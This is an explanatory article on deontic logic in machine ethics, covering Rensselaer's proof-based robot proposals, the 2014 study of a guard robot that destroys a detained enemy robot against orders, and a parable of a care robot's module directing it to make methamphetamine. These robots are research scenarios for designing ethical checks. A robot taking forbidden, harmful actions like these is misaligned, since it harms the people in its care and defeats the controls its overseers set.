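# Robots That Reason About Permissions and Obligations in Rescue and Detention

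## The aims of machine ethics and the logic of obligation

Researchers in machine ethics study how machines should treat people, and try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing actions. The older field of computer ethics is about how people should use machines. Much of the work on robots in machine ethics has drawn on a few military and rescue cases: a robot guarding a captured enemy, a robot under attack, a medic with too few supplies, and a rescuer who can reach only one of two victims. Some of the robots in those cases run on deontic logic, a formal logic for statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

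The field took shape in the autumn of 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium that brought computer scientists and philosophers together. The contents list (AAAI, 2005) has nineteen papers, which take different approaches. One describes a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, another discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and another proposes to control robots with mechanised deontic logic. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, a 2018 survey by Dennis and Slavkovik, gives a practical reason for the timing. Factory robots had long been strong enough to hurt people, but they worked in segregated spaces that only trained staff could enter. Machines that shared space with the public, such as pool cleaners, were too weak to do harm, whereas self-driving cars and care robots work near people and are strong enough to hurt them.

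The field's usual vocabulary comes from the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor, who published it in 2006. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his later version for general readers, starts with the *ethical impact agent*, which is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify the ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what it should do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will,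 and the standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor told engineers to aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The boundary between explicit and full agents is also disputed. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), reserves the ability to justify a decision for full agents, so he can call his own robot explicit although it cannot justify what it does. Moor, however, thought that asking for a justification was probably the best test of an explicit agent. On Moor's reading, logic is attractive because a robot that acts on a proof can present that proof when people ask for its reasons.

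Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use a similar scale in their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*. A machine has operational morality when its designers have settled the moral significance of its actions in advance, and functional morality when it makes moral judgements itself, without direct human instructions. Full moral agency is the level above both. Dennis and Slavkovik match operational morality to Moor's implicit agents and functional morality to his explicit ones. They think implicit agents are clearly better wherever they are sufficient, because engineers can evaluate their moral choices while building them. Explicit reasoning is the only option where the surroundings are too unpredictable or complex for engineers to do this.

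### Why rescue and war

Disasters and battlefields are such settings. Moor's example was Hurricane Katrina, and he considered the human relief effort in New Orleans afterward dangerously incompetent. A machine could track far more information and might decide more fairly whom to help first. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, described another case in an interview with Brown's Kevin Stacey, in which a rescue robot hears two faint cries from earthquake rubble, one from a child and one from an older adult, and has to choose which to follow.

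Hopes were higher for robots in war. Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, reports Wallach saying that robots might choose better than people because they may consider more courses of action. Ronald Arkin, who designed a software governor for armed robots, expected machines to behave more ethically than human soldiers, partly because machines follow rules of engagement exactly. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that a robot with rules installed still would not care about anyone. He did not object to software that schedules help for the wounded, but he feared that the military would extend it to weapons.

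The argument from unpredictability is the best of these. It gives good reason to think that a fixed list of responses won't cover every situation. It doesn't establish that a machine's own reasoning would do any better in the situations the list leaves out, which only working systems can settle.

### Acting only on proof

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, brought the deontic-logic proposal to the 2005 symposium. Their more general statement, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), begins with what they call the driving questions. They ask how people can ensure that robots always behave in an ethically correct way, how they can know this in advance through reasons in clear English, and how they can know that the particular code chosen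 by human overseers will constrain the robots' behaviour. The technologist Bill Joy, in a widely read essay of 2000, was pessimistic enough to recommend giving up dangerous technologies altogether. The Rensselaer group instead proposed that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic that humans have selected, that the action is permissible.

In practice, overseers first pick an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a blend. A blend might use one theory for doses of painkiller and another for mercy killing. The paper states no preference. Logicians turn the code into formulas, then add others for general matters such as time, events and actions, and for the place where the robot works, including the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given premises, then does the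 reasoning. The robot must take only permissible actions and perform every relevant action that is obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts. If the prover finds no answer, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work the question out.

Bringsjord and colleagues favor logic because ethicists themselves argue in declarative sentences and draw conclusions from them, and because logic has served computer science well. Their strongest reason is trust. A robot that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that its premises describe. But the proof does not show that the premises are true. Dennis and Slavkovik note that nearly all of machine ethics assumes, usually without stating it, that someone or something gives the reasoner an accurate and often subtle description of the situation.

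*Toward Responsible AI* (Zafeirakopoulos and Stefaneas, 2024) still recommends deontic logic as a framework for designing robots that make choices.

### The Navy's project

In May 2014 the US Office of Naval Research put $7.5 million over five years into this line of work, according to Tucker. Bello, a co-author of the 2006 proposal, was the officer in charge of the programme. He noted that Google's self-driving cars were on public roads while researchers were still catching up with the ethics and the law, and he did not want the military to be similarly unprepared where lives were at stake. He said even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. He expected the systems to find broader use in rescue and medicine, but would not rule out robots in war zones.

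Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) lists the team's members. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University led the project. Malle headed the work at Brown, and Bringsjord worked at Rensselaer with Naveen Govindarajulu and Mei Si. John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale were consultants.

Malle's laboratory studied how moral competence works in people. It collected the words people use to talk about morality, turned a theory of blame into a form a computer could use, and planned to test the finished robots on human subjects. Rensselaer supplied the logic, and Tufts supplied DIARC, the software architecture that was to join perception, language, reasoning and action in one robot. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe an early change to DIARC that makes it check each action in a script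 against a list of impermissible actions before executing the script, and look for a substitute for any that match. If there is no substitute, DIARC consults a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, on whether to override the ban.

Bringsjord planned for the reasoner to check every decision very quickly with simple logics. Anything ethically charged would trigger slower deliberation in more expressive ones. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute explained this with the case of a robot medic that is carrying urgent medication to a field hospital when it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot must first decide whether to stop. If it does, it finds that the Marine may bleed to death unless it applies traction, which will cause him intense pain, and it must then decide whether it is permitted to cause that pain.

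The partners had slightly different ideas of the end product. Malle told Stacey that hoping for a single moral module in a robot would be a grave mistake, because human moral competence is spread over perception, learning, decision and speech. The project accommodated both views, and the plans on its Tufts University page include a hierarchy of formal systems as well as the study of feelings, norms and conversation.

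### Standard deontic logic

The simplest common system is standard deontic logic (SDL), which extends ordinary propositional logic. Propositional logic treats whole sentences as units. Let *p* stand for "the medic applies a splint" and *q* for "the medic gives morphine". Then ¬*p* means that the medic does not apply a splint, *p* ∧ *q* means that it does both, and *p* → *q* means that if it applies a splint, it gives morphine. *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

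SDL adds one operator, O. The formula O*p* reads "it is obligatory that *p*". Permission and prohibition need no symbols of their own:

- *p* is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: ¬O¬*p*.

Three principles govern the operator, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets them out:

- **Necessitation.** If logic alone proves *p*, then O*p* holds as well. (This does not make obligatory whatever happens to be true.)
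- **Distribution.** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- **No conflicts.** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The logic can be interpreted in terms of possible worlds, or ways the world might be. A world is acceptable if everybody in it meets every obligation. O*p* means that *p* is true in every acceptable world, and *p* is permitted if it is true in at least one. The no-conflicts axiom amounts to assuming that there is always at least one acceptable world.

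A further rule, inheritance, makes whatever follows logically from something obligatory obligatory too. If *p* → *q* is a theorem, necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), and distribution then gives O*p* → O*q*. The rule seems harmless, even indispensable, since a robot medic that ought to apply a splint and give morphine surely ought to give morphine.

The 2006 paper's hospital example illustrates what such a logic can do. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off, freeing organs for five people on waiting lists. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Of four candidate codes, the first requires the first robot to end life support, and a harsher one also requires the second robot to delay the drug. A kinder code forbids only the delay, and the kindest forbids both acts. Bringsjord and colleagues checked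 whether the best outcome, in which both patients get their care, follows from each code, and found that it follows only from the kindest.

The 2006 version used a richer logic that includes agents, but *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) reproduced the result in plain standard deontic logic (SDL). Its prover, Hyper, searched for an acceptable world in which the kindest code is in force but the best outcome does not occur, and established in 2.596 seconds that there is none. The theorem shows only that if everyone does what the code demands, things turn out as the code intends. The 2006 version assumes, rather than proves, that the robots meet their stringent obligations.

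Two and a half seconds is also a long time for a problem with two robots and one questionable act each. Bringsjord and colleagues had listed speed among the threats to their method, since expressive logics are slow. They expected a real application to need at most about four million formulas and believed that theorem provers could handle that many. They also admitted that the method is useless where people cannot formulate an ethical code, and advised against sending robots into life-or-death situations of that kind.

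### The wounded soldier and the gentle blow

They put the threat of human wrongdoing first. A robot that meets their two conditions never does wrong itself, but the conditions don't cover what it should do after someone else has done wrong. Such situations are common in rescue and detention. A battlefield medic's work begins after someone has shot a soldier, and rules on the treatment of prisoners exist because guards sometimes hit them. SDL handles these cases badly, and two old paradoxes show why.

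Arthur Prior introduced the Good Samaritan paradox in 1958, using a robbery victim instead of a soldier. Let *t* mean that the medic treats the soldier and *w* that the soldier is wounded.

1. The medic ought to treat the wounded soldier: O(*t* ∧ *w*).
2. Logic proves (*t* ∧ *w*) → *w*.
3. By inheritance, O(*t* ∧ *w*) → O*w*.
4. Therefore O*w*: the soldier ought to be wounded.

Any decent code will also contain O¬*w*, so the no-conflicts axiom makes the code inconsistent. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Session 2* credit a natural repair to James Forrester. The wound is a fact, not part of the duty, so the first line should read *w* ∧ O*t*, meaning that the soldier is wounded, and the medic ought to treat him. O*w* no longer follows from this.

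The repair fails for a variant that Lennart Åqvist found in 1967, which carries over easily to a prison camp. A sentry robot ought to know that a guard is beating a detainee. Nobody can know what is false, so "the robot knows that the guard is beating him" implies "the guard is beating him". By inheritance, the guard ought to be beating him. This time the beating cannot be moved outside the duty, because it is what the robot has a duty to know.

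Forrester's own puzzle, the "gentle murder" paradox of 1984, is worse. We can replace the killer in it with a guard who is going to strike a prisoner. Let *s* mean that the guard strikes the prisoner and *g* that the guard strikes the prisoner gently.

1. The guard ought not to strike: O¬*s*.
2. If he strikes, he ought to strike gently: *s* → O*g*.
3. He strikes: *s*.
4. From 2 and 3, O*g*.
5. Striking gently is striking, so logic proves *g* → *s*, and by inheritance O*g* → O*s*.
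6. Therefore O*s*: the guard ought to strike the prisoner.

Line 6 contradicts line 1. The second line is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only because someone has broken another duty. The starting sentences make sense together, and sentences like them are common in military law and ordinary morality. Yet they are inconsistent in SDL, and in classical logic a contradiction proves everything. This would be disastrous for a robot that acts only on proofs of permission, since its prover could derive permission for any action. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a logic that tolerates contradictions would prevent them from proving everything but would not remove O*s*.

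Shifting the operator does not help, because a gentle blow is one act, and no rewriting can make the gentleness obligatory without making the blow obligatory too. Putting the whole conditional under the operator, as O(*s* → *g*), "it ought to be that if he strikes, he strikes gently", does not help either. That formula follows from the ban on striking, because ¬*s* implies *s* → *g*, and O(*s* → ¬*g*) follows by the same reasoning. A code in this form would therefore recommend a gentle blow and a savage one equally.

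Inheritance seems to cause the problem, and a logician could block it by giving up necessitation. That would not resolve an older puzzle, from Roderick Chisholm in 1963, which Bringsjord and colleagues quote. In their version, Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He does not perform it. Distribution applied to the first two claims yields a duty to tell the patient, and the last two yield a duty not to.

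### Conflicting duties and richer logics

SDL also fails in cases where nobody has done anything wrong. Scheutz and Malle define a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought, all things considered, to do A, ought also to do B, and cannot do both. In symbols this is OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B), where ◇ means "it is physically possible that". A rescuer who has time to reach only one of two drowning swimmers faces such a dilemma. The three formulas are consistent by themselves, but SDL allows the two obligations to be combined into one, O(A ∧ B). If "ought" implies "can", then ◇(A ∧ B) follows, which contradicts the third formula.

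Scheutz and Malle give the example of a care robot whose patient wakes in terrible pain. The robot must keep pain low, but it must not give medication without a supervisor's permission, and the line to the supervisor is dead. They suggest the robot could reason that, because it cannot obtain permission, it has no duty to obtain it, and that it may then also drop the ban on acting without permission. The last step is doubtful. The robot can obey that ban by doing nothing, so "ought implies can" does not release it from the ban.

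Many conflicts are milder than this because one duty plainly outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between keeping a lunch appointment and helping a choking child. The robot medic's choice between following its delivery order and helping the bleeding Marine may be another. SDL cannot express even these conflicts, because it does not allow obligations to conflict and cannot record that one is stronger than another.

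Each failure suggested an addition to the logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontic logicians almost all agree that contrary-to-duty obligations need more than a one-place operator and the material conditional, but they still disagree about what the replacement should be. A logic for robots must also represent agents and actions. O*p* means that *p* ought to be true but doesn't specify who should make it true, so the 2006 hospital example used the philosopher John Horty's logic, which can express "this robot ought to see to it that *p*". The sentry's case requires formulas that combine knowledge and obligation. Rensselaer's later system, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), has operators for belief, knowledge, desire, intention and obligation, and terms for events in time.

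## A robot guarding a prisoner: the 2014 study of weakness of will

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is doing what one believes one ought not to do because one wants to. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) used DCEC to ask whether a robot could suffer from it. Their human example is Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out but does so when he is with friends who drink hard. Their military example is a robot that knows it ought not to torture or execute prisoners for revenge and does so anyway.

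The researchers don't think a robot could have weakness of will in the full human sense. Bringsjord holds that this requires subjective experience, so only persons can have it, and that robots can't be persons. A badly engineered robot could still have what the researchers, following the philosopher John Pollock, call an "intellectual" version, with the same pattern of belief, desire and action but no feeling behind it. Words like "believes" and "wants" therefore don't imply feeling when applied to a robot. A robot believes something if a formula expressing it is among its stored premises or follows from them.

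### Robert and the sparkbot

*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), a lecture that reprints the core of the study, describes the scenario. The guard is Robert, a Nao, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. The prisoner is a "sparkbot", one of a class of enemy robots. Sparkbots have driven into Robert in the past, knocking it over and damaging it badly, and ever since it has had a standing desire to destroy any sparkbot it can. The strength of this desire can range from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). The researchers stipulated both the injury and the desire.

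Robert, a robot, has an order to detain and hold any sparkbot it comes across. It finds one, immobilises it and holds it, but then develops a desire for revenge. Robert proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, but destroys it anyway. In a second sequence, Robert has the same desire, but an ethical reasoning system controls it from the level of its operating system, and it resists the desire.

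The group chose revenge because human soldiers have sometimes given in to it. They arranged the case so that Robert could get revenge only by disobeying a direct order. If a soldier has clearance to kill an enemy, he may also get revenge by killing him, and nobody could then tell whether he was obeying or giving in.

A robot can behave as if it had a grudge even if nobody programmed one. In the group's account of how the first sequence could come about, Robert begins as a rescue robot, and its makers install a self-defence module, *selfd*, to protect it in the field. Its handlers later give it the job of acquiring and managing detainees, and install a second module, *deta*, which someone has supposedly shown to be free of problems. The self-defence module is also harmless on its own, but trouble starts when both are running.

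A made-up pair of rules shows how this could happen. *selfd* makes the robot want to disable any machine that has attacked it and is still within reach, and *deta* requires it to keep detainees unharmed. The self-defence rule is sensible on a rescue mission, where an attacker within reach is a threat. In a detention camp, the same rule applies to a prisoner who attacked the robot once and is now within reach all day. If the robot acted on it, anyone watching would see a guard taking revenge on a helpless captive, when in fact the engineer who wrote the rule had never thought about prisoners.

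The demonstration used real robots, but it was staged, so it does not show how often modules would clash like this in practice. The designers built in the self-restraint seen in the second sequence. The demonstration's value is in the definition it illustrates, which is precise enough to test.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

DCEC has terms for agents and times, which SDL lacks, and it can quantify over them, so one formula can cover every guard or every moment. Its basic statement about behaviour is `happens(action(a, α), t)`, which means "agent *a* does α at moment *t*". It also has terms for fluents, which are conditions that can start and stop. Capturing the sparkbot initiates the fluent "the sparkbot is in custody", and releasing it terminates that fluent. The formula `holds(f, t)` means that fluent *f* is true at moment *t*.

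On top of this come the operators for mental states and speech. Each takes a moment, and all but common knowledge take an agent:

- P, K and B for what an agent perceives, knows and believes
- D and I for what it desires and intends
- S for what it says, either to someone in particular or in general
- C for common knowledge
- O for what it ought to do

The operators can nest, so "the robot believes that its commander knows that the prisoner is hurt" is a single formula.

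Obligation in DCEC is conditional. The formula `O(a*, t, φ, happens(action(a*, α), t′))` means "at *t*, if φ is the case, *a* ought to do α at *t*′". In Robert's order, the condition is that a sparkbot is in custody, and the required action is to hold it unharmed. For an unconditional duty, the condition is trivially true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, write a nursing robot's duty to look after its patient this way, as a duty that applies at every moment.

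In the published grammar, the content of a duty is always an action that happens, so a ban must be written as a duty either to do something incompatible with the banned act or to perform an act of refraining. The study therefore describes the guard with two incompatible actions, one required and one forbidden.

The asterisk marks an agent's reference to itself as itself. Robert might know that the Nao in the third bay ought to hold the prisoner without knowing that it is the Nao in the third bay, and then it would do nothing. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues argue that moral competence seems to need this kind of self-reference, because people are morally competent partly because they know what they themselves ought to do. The group's laboratory at Rensselaer, the RAIR Lab, tested self-reference with three robots. The robots knew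 that two of them would get a "pill" that left them unable to speak and that the third would get a placebo. When the lab asked whether they had received the silencing pill, one answered that it didn't know, registered that it had just spoken, and concluded that it must have had the placebo.

The calculus also has rules of inference. An agent knows what it perceives, believes what it knows, and knows only what is true. Another rule is sensibly cautious: if a commander tells Robert that the sparkbot is dangerous, Robert comes to believe that the commander believes this. Two further rules lead from duty to intention and from intention to action, and both matter a great deal for akrasia.

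The "gentle murder" proof, which ended with "the guard ought to strike the prisoner", can't be carried out in DCEC. The proof relied on inheritance, the principle that if an act is required, whatever it implies is required too. DCEC's published rules allow a prover to replace a duty's condition with an equivalent one, but none of them allows inheritance.

### Eight conditions for an akratic act

The group calls its definition Augustinian, after Augustine of Hippo. The left column gives the definition's eight conditions in plain words, and the right column applies them to Robert.

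| Condition | The guard |
|---|---|
| The agent believes that it ought to do a certain act. | Robert believes that it ought to go on holding the sparkbot unharmed. |
| It desires to do a different act. | It desires to destroy the sparkbot. |
| Doing the desired act rules out doing the required one. | A guard that destroys its prisoner is not holding it unharmed. |
| The agent knows this. | Robert knows that it can't do both. |
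| At the time of acting, the desire overrides the belief about duty. | Robert intends to destroy the sparkbot and does not intend to go on holding it. |
| The agent does the forbidden act. | Robert destroys the sparkbot. |
| It does so because of the desire. | Without the grudge, Robert would not have done it. |
| At some later time it believes that it ought to have done the required act instead. | With the sparkbot in pieces, Robert believes that it ought to have held it unharmed. |

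Most of the conditions rule out another kind of failure. A robot with no belief about its duty is ignorant, or working for the other side. A robot that doesn't know the two acts exclude each other may just have misjudged how hard it could grip. If Robert trips and falls on the sparkbot, the desire isn't the cause. The later belief, labelled "regret" in the lecture, is meant to exclude a robot that has changed its mind about what it ought to do.

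The paper's own summary doesn't quite match the definition. In the summary, the robot desires to refrain from firing on prisoners but slips into doing so, just as Jones earnestly desires not to get drunk. The definition requires a desire to do the forbidden act, not a desire to refrain, so a robot whose only relevant desire was to hold its fire would not count as akratic.

Seven of the conditions translate directly into DCEC formulas. A robot is akratic if all seven can be derived from the pooled premises of its operating system and every module installed on it. The calculus has no formula for the condition that the desire *causes* the act, so the RAIR Lab expressed it as a fact about proofs. One can derive that Robert destroys the sparkbot when the desire is among the premises, but not when it is removed. For the akrasia demonstration, the lab used its own DCEC prover, ShadowProver.

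The formulas omit part of the verbal definition. In words, the robot's desire has to override its belief about duty when it acts. The formula for this requires only that the robot intend the forbidden act and not intend the required one. The belief about duty appears in a separate formula for an earlier time, and again in the "regret" formula for a later time. A robot that believed at noon that it ought to spare the prisoner, lost that belief at 12:05, destroyed the prisoner, and regained the belief at 12:10 could meet every formal condition without ever acting against its judgement. Requiring the robot to hold the belief when it acts as well would fix this.

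The formulas also omit the strength of the desire, from 1 to 5, so the prover treats a slight wish to destroy the sparkbot the same as an irresistible one. The authors call their condition on overriding "humbling" because they have only a mechanical stand-in for the surge of emotion that people feel when they give in to temptation.

The test for causation also has a gap. It removes the desire from the premises and checks whether the act can still be derived. But if a rule in the self-defence module generates the desire, the prover can derive the desire again, and then the act. Robert's grudge would then fail the test even though it caused the act. To avoid this, the test would have to remove the rule as well.

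### "If I had hurt this prisoner"

A robot that tests itself for akrasia only after acting detects it too late to prevent the act. The RAIR Lab therefore lists two abilities a robot needs to conclude that it must not hurt a prisoner. It has to detect akrasia and reason about things that haven't happened, as in "if I had hurt this prisoner, I would have acted akratically".

The ordinary conditional of propositional logic doesn't work here because it is true whenever its first part is false. Since Robert hasn't hurt the prisoner, "if I hurt the prisoner, I act akratically" is true, but so are "if I hurt the prisoner, I do *not* act akratically" and "if I hurt the prisoner, I win a medal". A robot needs a conditional that states what *would* follow if its first part were true.

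The natural procedure is for the robot to suppose that it hurts the prisoner, change as little else about the situation as possible, and check whether all eight conditions hold. If they do, the robot drops the supposition and concludes that hurting the prisoner would have been akratic.

The group's planned architecture puts reasoning of this kind in the top layer of a stack of four, which was to work alongside DIARC, the Tufts robot software:

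1. A fast, shallow layer screens everything that comes in from DIARC. Its model is the framework behind Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.
2. If the case seems to need ethical deliberation, an analogical layer looks for a similar case in which the system has already made a decision.
3. If the analogy is inconclusive, DCEC takes over, with more power and less speed.
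4. A version of DCEC with a proper conditional handles counterfactuals, such as "if the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have thrived".

The arrangement saves time, but it makes everything depend on the bottom layer. If the fast check there accepts destroying a machine that once attacked the robot as routine self-defence, the action never reaches the slower layers.

According to the lab's summary, the group showed how to do the subjunctive reasoning in DCEC itself, but this architecture adds a fourth layer because plain DCEC has only the ordinary conditional. The two accounts are consistent if a program outside the logic makes the supposition and then calls the prover.

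The subjunctive step also does less than the lab's description suggests. An act is akratic only if the agent already believes that it ought to do something else, so Robert can't learn that hurting prisoners is wrong by working out that it would be akratic. It can learn that its own software contains a desire that would lead it to break a rule it accepts, which is useful in the way that a fault diagnosis is.

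### Does the logic leave room for akrasia?

DCEC's rule about duty has three premises: the agent believes that the condition of a duty is met, it believes that it has the duty under that condition, and it does have that duty. The conclusion is that the agent knows that it *intends* to do its duty. Under another rule, an agent that intends an action perceives itself doing it.

Suppose for simplicity that everything in the guard's case happens at a single moment, which the definition allows.

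1. Robert believes that a sparkbot is in its custody.
2. Robert believes that, in that case, it ought to hold the sparkbot unharmed.
3. Robert really ought to do so in that case, since those are its orders.
4. By the rule about duty, Robert knows that it intends to hold the sparkbot unharmed.
5. What Robert knows is true, so it does intend this.
6. By the rule about intention, Robert perceives itself holding the sparkbot unharmed.
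7. What it perceives it knows, and what it knows is true. So Robert holds the sparkbot unharmed.

This contradicts the definition of akrasia in two places. Line 5 conflicts with the condition that Robert does not intend to go on holding the sparkbot, and line 7 conflicts with the conditions that Robert destroys the sparkbot and that destroying it rules out holding it. Under these rules, an agent that has a duty and knows it will carry it out. Socrates argued in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody knowingly chooses the worse course, and DCEC's rules come close to building his view into the logic.

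Spreading the case over time doesn't help much. Robert might intend at noon to hold the prisoner and no longer intend it at five past. But the order is still in force at five past, so the rule produces the intention again. (In the published version, the rule about intention dates the action to the moment of intending even when the agent intends to act later. Taken literally, a robot that plans to release a prisoner tomorrow releases him today. This is presumably a slip.)

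The rule leaves two gaps, but neither makes Robert, the guard, akratic. A robot can fail to do its duty if it doesn't believe that the duty's condition is met, but if Robert doesn't realise that it has a prisoner, its failing is ignorance. A robot can also go against a duty that it mistakenly thinks it has, since the rule covers only real duties. That would be akrasia by the eight conditions, but Robert isn't mistaken about its duty.

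The guard's full set of premises is inconsistent, so a classical prover can derive from it both that Robert believes in its duty, desires revenge and destroys the prisoner, and that it does none of these things. All the conditions for akrasia are therefore met trivially except the test for causation, which requires that something *not* be derivable once the desire is removed. The robot counts as akratic if removing the desire makes the premises consistent. If they remain inconsistent, it doesn't count as akratic, although its reasoning may be more seriously flawed.

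The subjunctive step has the same problem. If Robert can already prove from its premises that it holds the sparkbot unharmed, then adding "I destroy the sparkbot" produces a contradiction, from which Robert can derive both that the act would be akratic and that it wouldn't. The robot has to suspend a premise or a rule before it can suppose its own wrongdoing. Duties that arise from its own wrongdoing pose a similar difficulty. DCEC can represent what a sentry robot ought to do after a human guard hits someone, but a robot that follows these rules never knowingly breaks a real duty of its own, so it never has to make amends for doing so.

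The rules make more sense as a specification of how a robot should work than as a description of how every robot does work. The group allows modules that don't run on logic, and a neural network with a duty won't necessarily form an intention to fulfill it. An engineer who finds a contradiction, then, learns that some module won't behave as the specification requires. DCEC also has no rule that leads from desire to intention or action, so if a grudge leads to an attack, it must do so through something somebody has put into a module. This fits the group's diagnosis of bad engineering.

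### Weak will or conflicting modules

Given that diagnosis, a reader could object that Robert isn't weak-willed. One module contains a rule about attackers and another a rule about detainees, and the programmers failed to notice that a detainee can also be an attacker. The researchers partly concede this, writing of "outwardly akratic-seeming behavior" and saying their concern is engineering, not philosophy.

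An internal conflict doesn't by itself settle whether Robert is akratic, because people may have similar conflicts. Haas (2014), in *Weakness of Will*, uses computational modelling and neuroscience to explain why people act against their better judgement, and attributes it to poor interaction between systems inside the agent. If she is right, finding two badly coordinated subsystems in Robert is no reason to deny that Robert is akratic, and might even be evidence for it.

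Robert seems to lack a single agent to whom the judgement belongs. The definition pools the premises of all the modules and attributes the result to "I". The belief about duty may come entirely from one module and the desire from another, without any part of the robot ever comparing them. Jones, at the bar, has both his resolution and the next highball in mind. In Robert's first sequence, the robot derives its duty before attacking, which brings it closer to Jones, but the pooled definition doesn't require this. The duty only has to be derivable, so a prover could find the proof long after the robot has destroyed the sparkbot.

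The case, as the group sets it up, is better described as a conflict between modules than as weakness of will. This matters in practice because the fault then lies with whoever installed *deta* without checking it against *selfd*, rather than with the guard.

### An ethical layer in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose to catch such conflicts with an *ethical substrate*, a layer of the operating system between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level software. It would check every module's plans and actions, even those of modules with their own ethical safeguards. Ideally it would also vet every change to the robot, such as a new module or an update. They were inspired partly by the security mechanisms in ordinary operating systems, which apply to all applications, and partly by recent mathematical proofs that the core of an operating system has certain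 desirable properties.

They argue for it with a parable set in 2084. A healthcare company runs robots that look after the dying, and buys them an empathy module called COLT because patients live longer with sympathetic carers. One patient is a struggling historian with leukaemia and a six-year-old daughter who will probably become homeless when he dies. The robot finds, among his things, an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is the right thing to do and instructs the robot to start production. The operating system blocks only obvious and immediate harms, such as firing a gun at someone, so it does not stop the robot.

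The company had approved COLT as posing no ethical or physical risk. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise what was wrong with that kind of approval. They give each module lists of what it declares obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of what it knows and can do. *Checking a module alone* means combining these with the robot's knowledge of the world and testing whether a contradiction follows. *Checking all modules together* means pooling every module's information, adding the robot's own ethical rules, and running the same test. They note that their laboratory's 2006 proposal used only the module-by-module check.

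Their worked example is a cut-down version of the parable:

- The caring module, COLT, makes it obligatory for the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information-gathering module has found that the patient needs money, and that the robot has no other legal way to get any.
- The robot's general knowledge is that taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money, that giving money requires having it, that having it requires selling drugs or some other, legal activity, and that selling drugs is illegal.
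- The robot's own rules forbid illegal acts.

In the proof, the robot takes care of the patient, so it gives him money, which means it has money. It therefore either sells drugs or does something legal. Nothing legal is available, so it sells drugs, which is illegal and forbidden. No inconsistency appears when each module is checked alone, but an off-the-shelf theorem prover called SNARK finds one when everything is combined.

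The example doesn't cleanly isolate the benefit of pooling, because the printed version also lists "the robot takes care of needs" as a fact in the robot's general knowledge. The information module and that general knowledge are then enough to prove that the robot sells drugs, without COLT. The module passes the check on single modules only because that check leaves out the robot's ban on illegal acts. Moving the fact about needs to COLT repairs the example. COLT alone then gives no reason to raise money, the information module alone gives no reason to help, and only the combination leads to drug dealing.

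Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use SDL for the illustration and say it is only a first approximation, but the example doesn't produce a contradiction in SDL. "Illegal acts are forbidden" and "the robot commits an illegal act" are consistent, since people do forbidden things all the time. A contradiction would require the robot to have a *duty* to break the law. In SDL, a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do another only if the first logically entails the second, and here the connection depends on the patient being poor, which isn't a logical truth. The chapter explains the rule more loosely, as covering whatever an obligatory state "causes". On that reading, the duty to care does imply a duty to deal drugs, which contradicts the ban on illegal acts.

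The looser rule would produce many false alarms. Setting a broken leg causes pain, so a robot medic with a duty to set legs would acquire a duty to cause pain, and any rule against causing pain would then make its duties inconsistent. The doctrine of double effect is meant to distinguish acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones, which a consistency test alone can't do.

The pooled check is the right kind of test for Robert. It could have found the clash between self-defence and detention on the day the handlers installed the second module, before there was any prisoner to hurt. It has to run again whenever the modules change, because a module that was safe before may not be safe alongside a new one. Searching for a contradiction also takes longer as the pool grows.

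### What happens after the alarm

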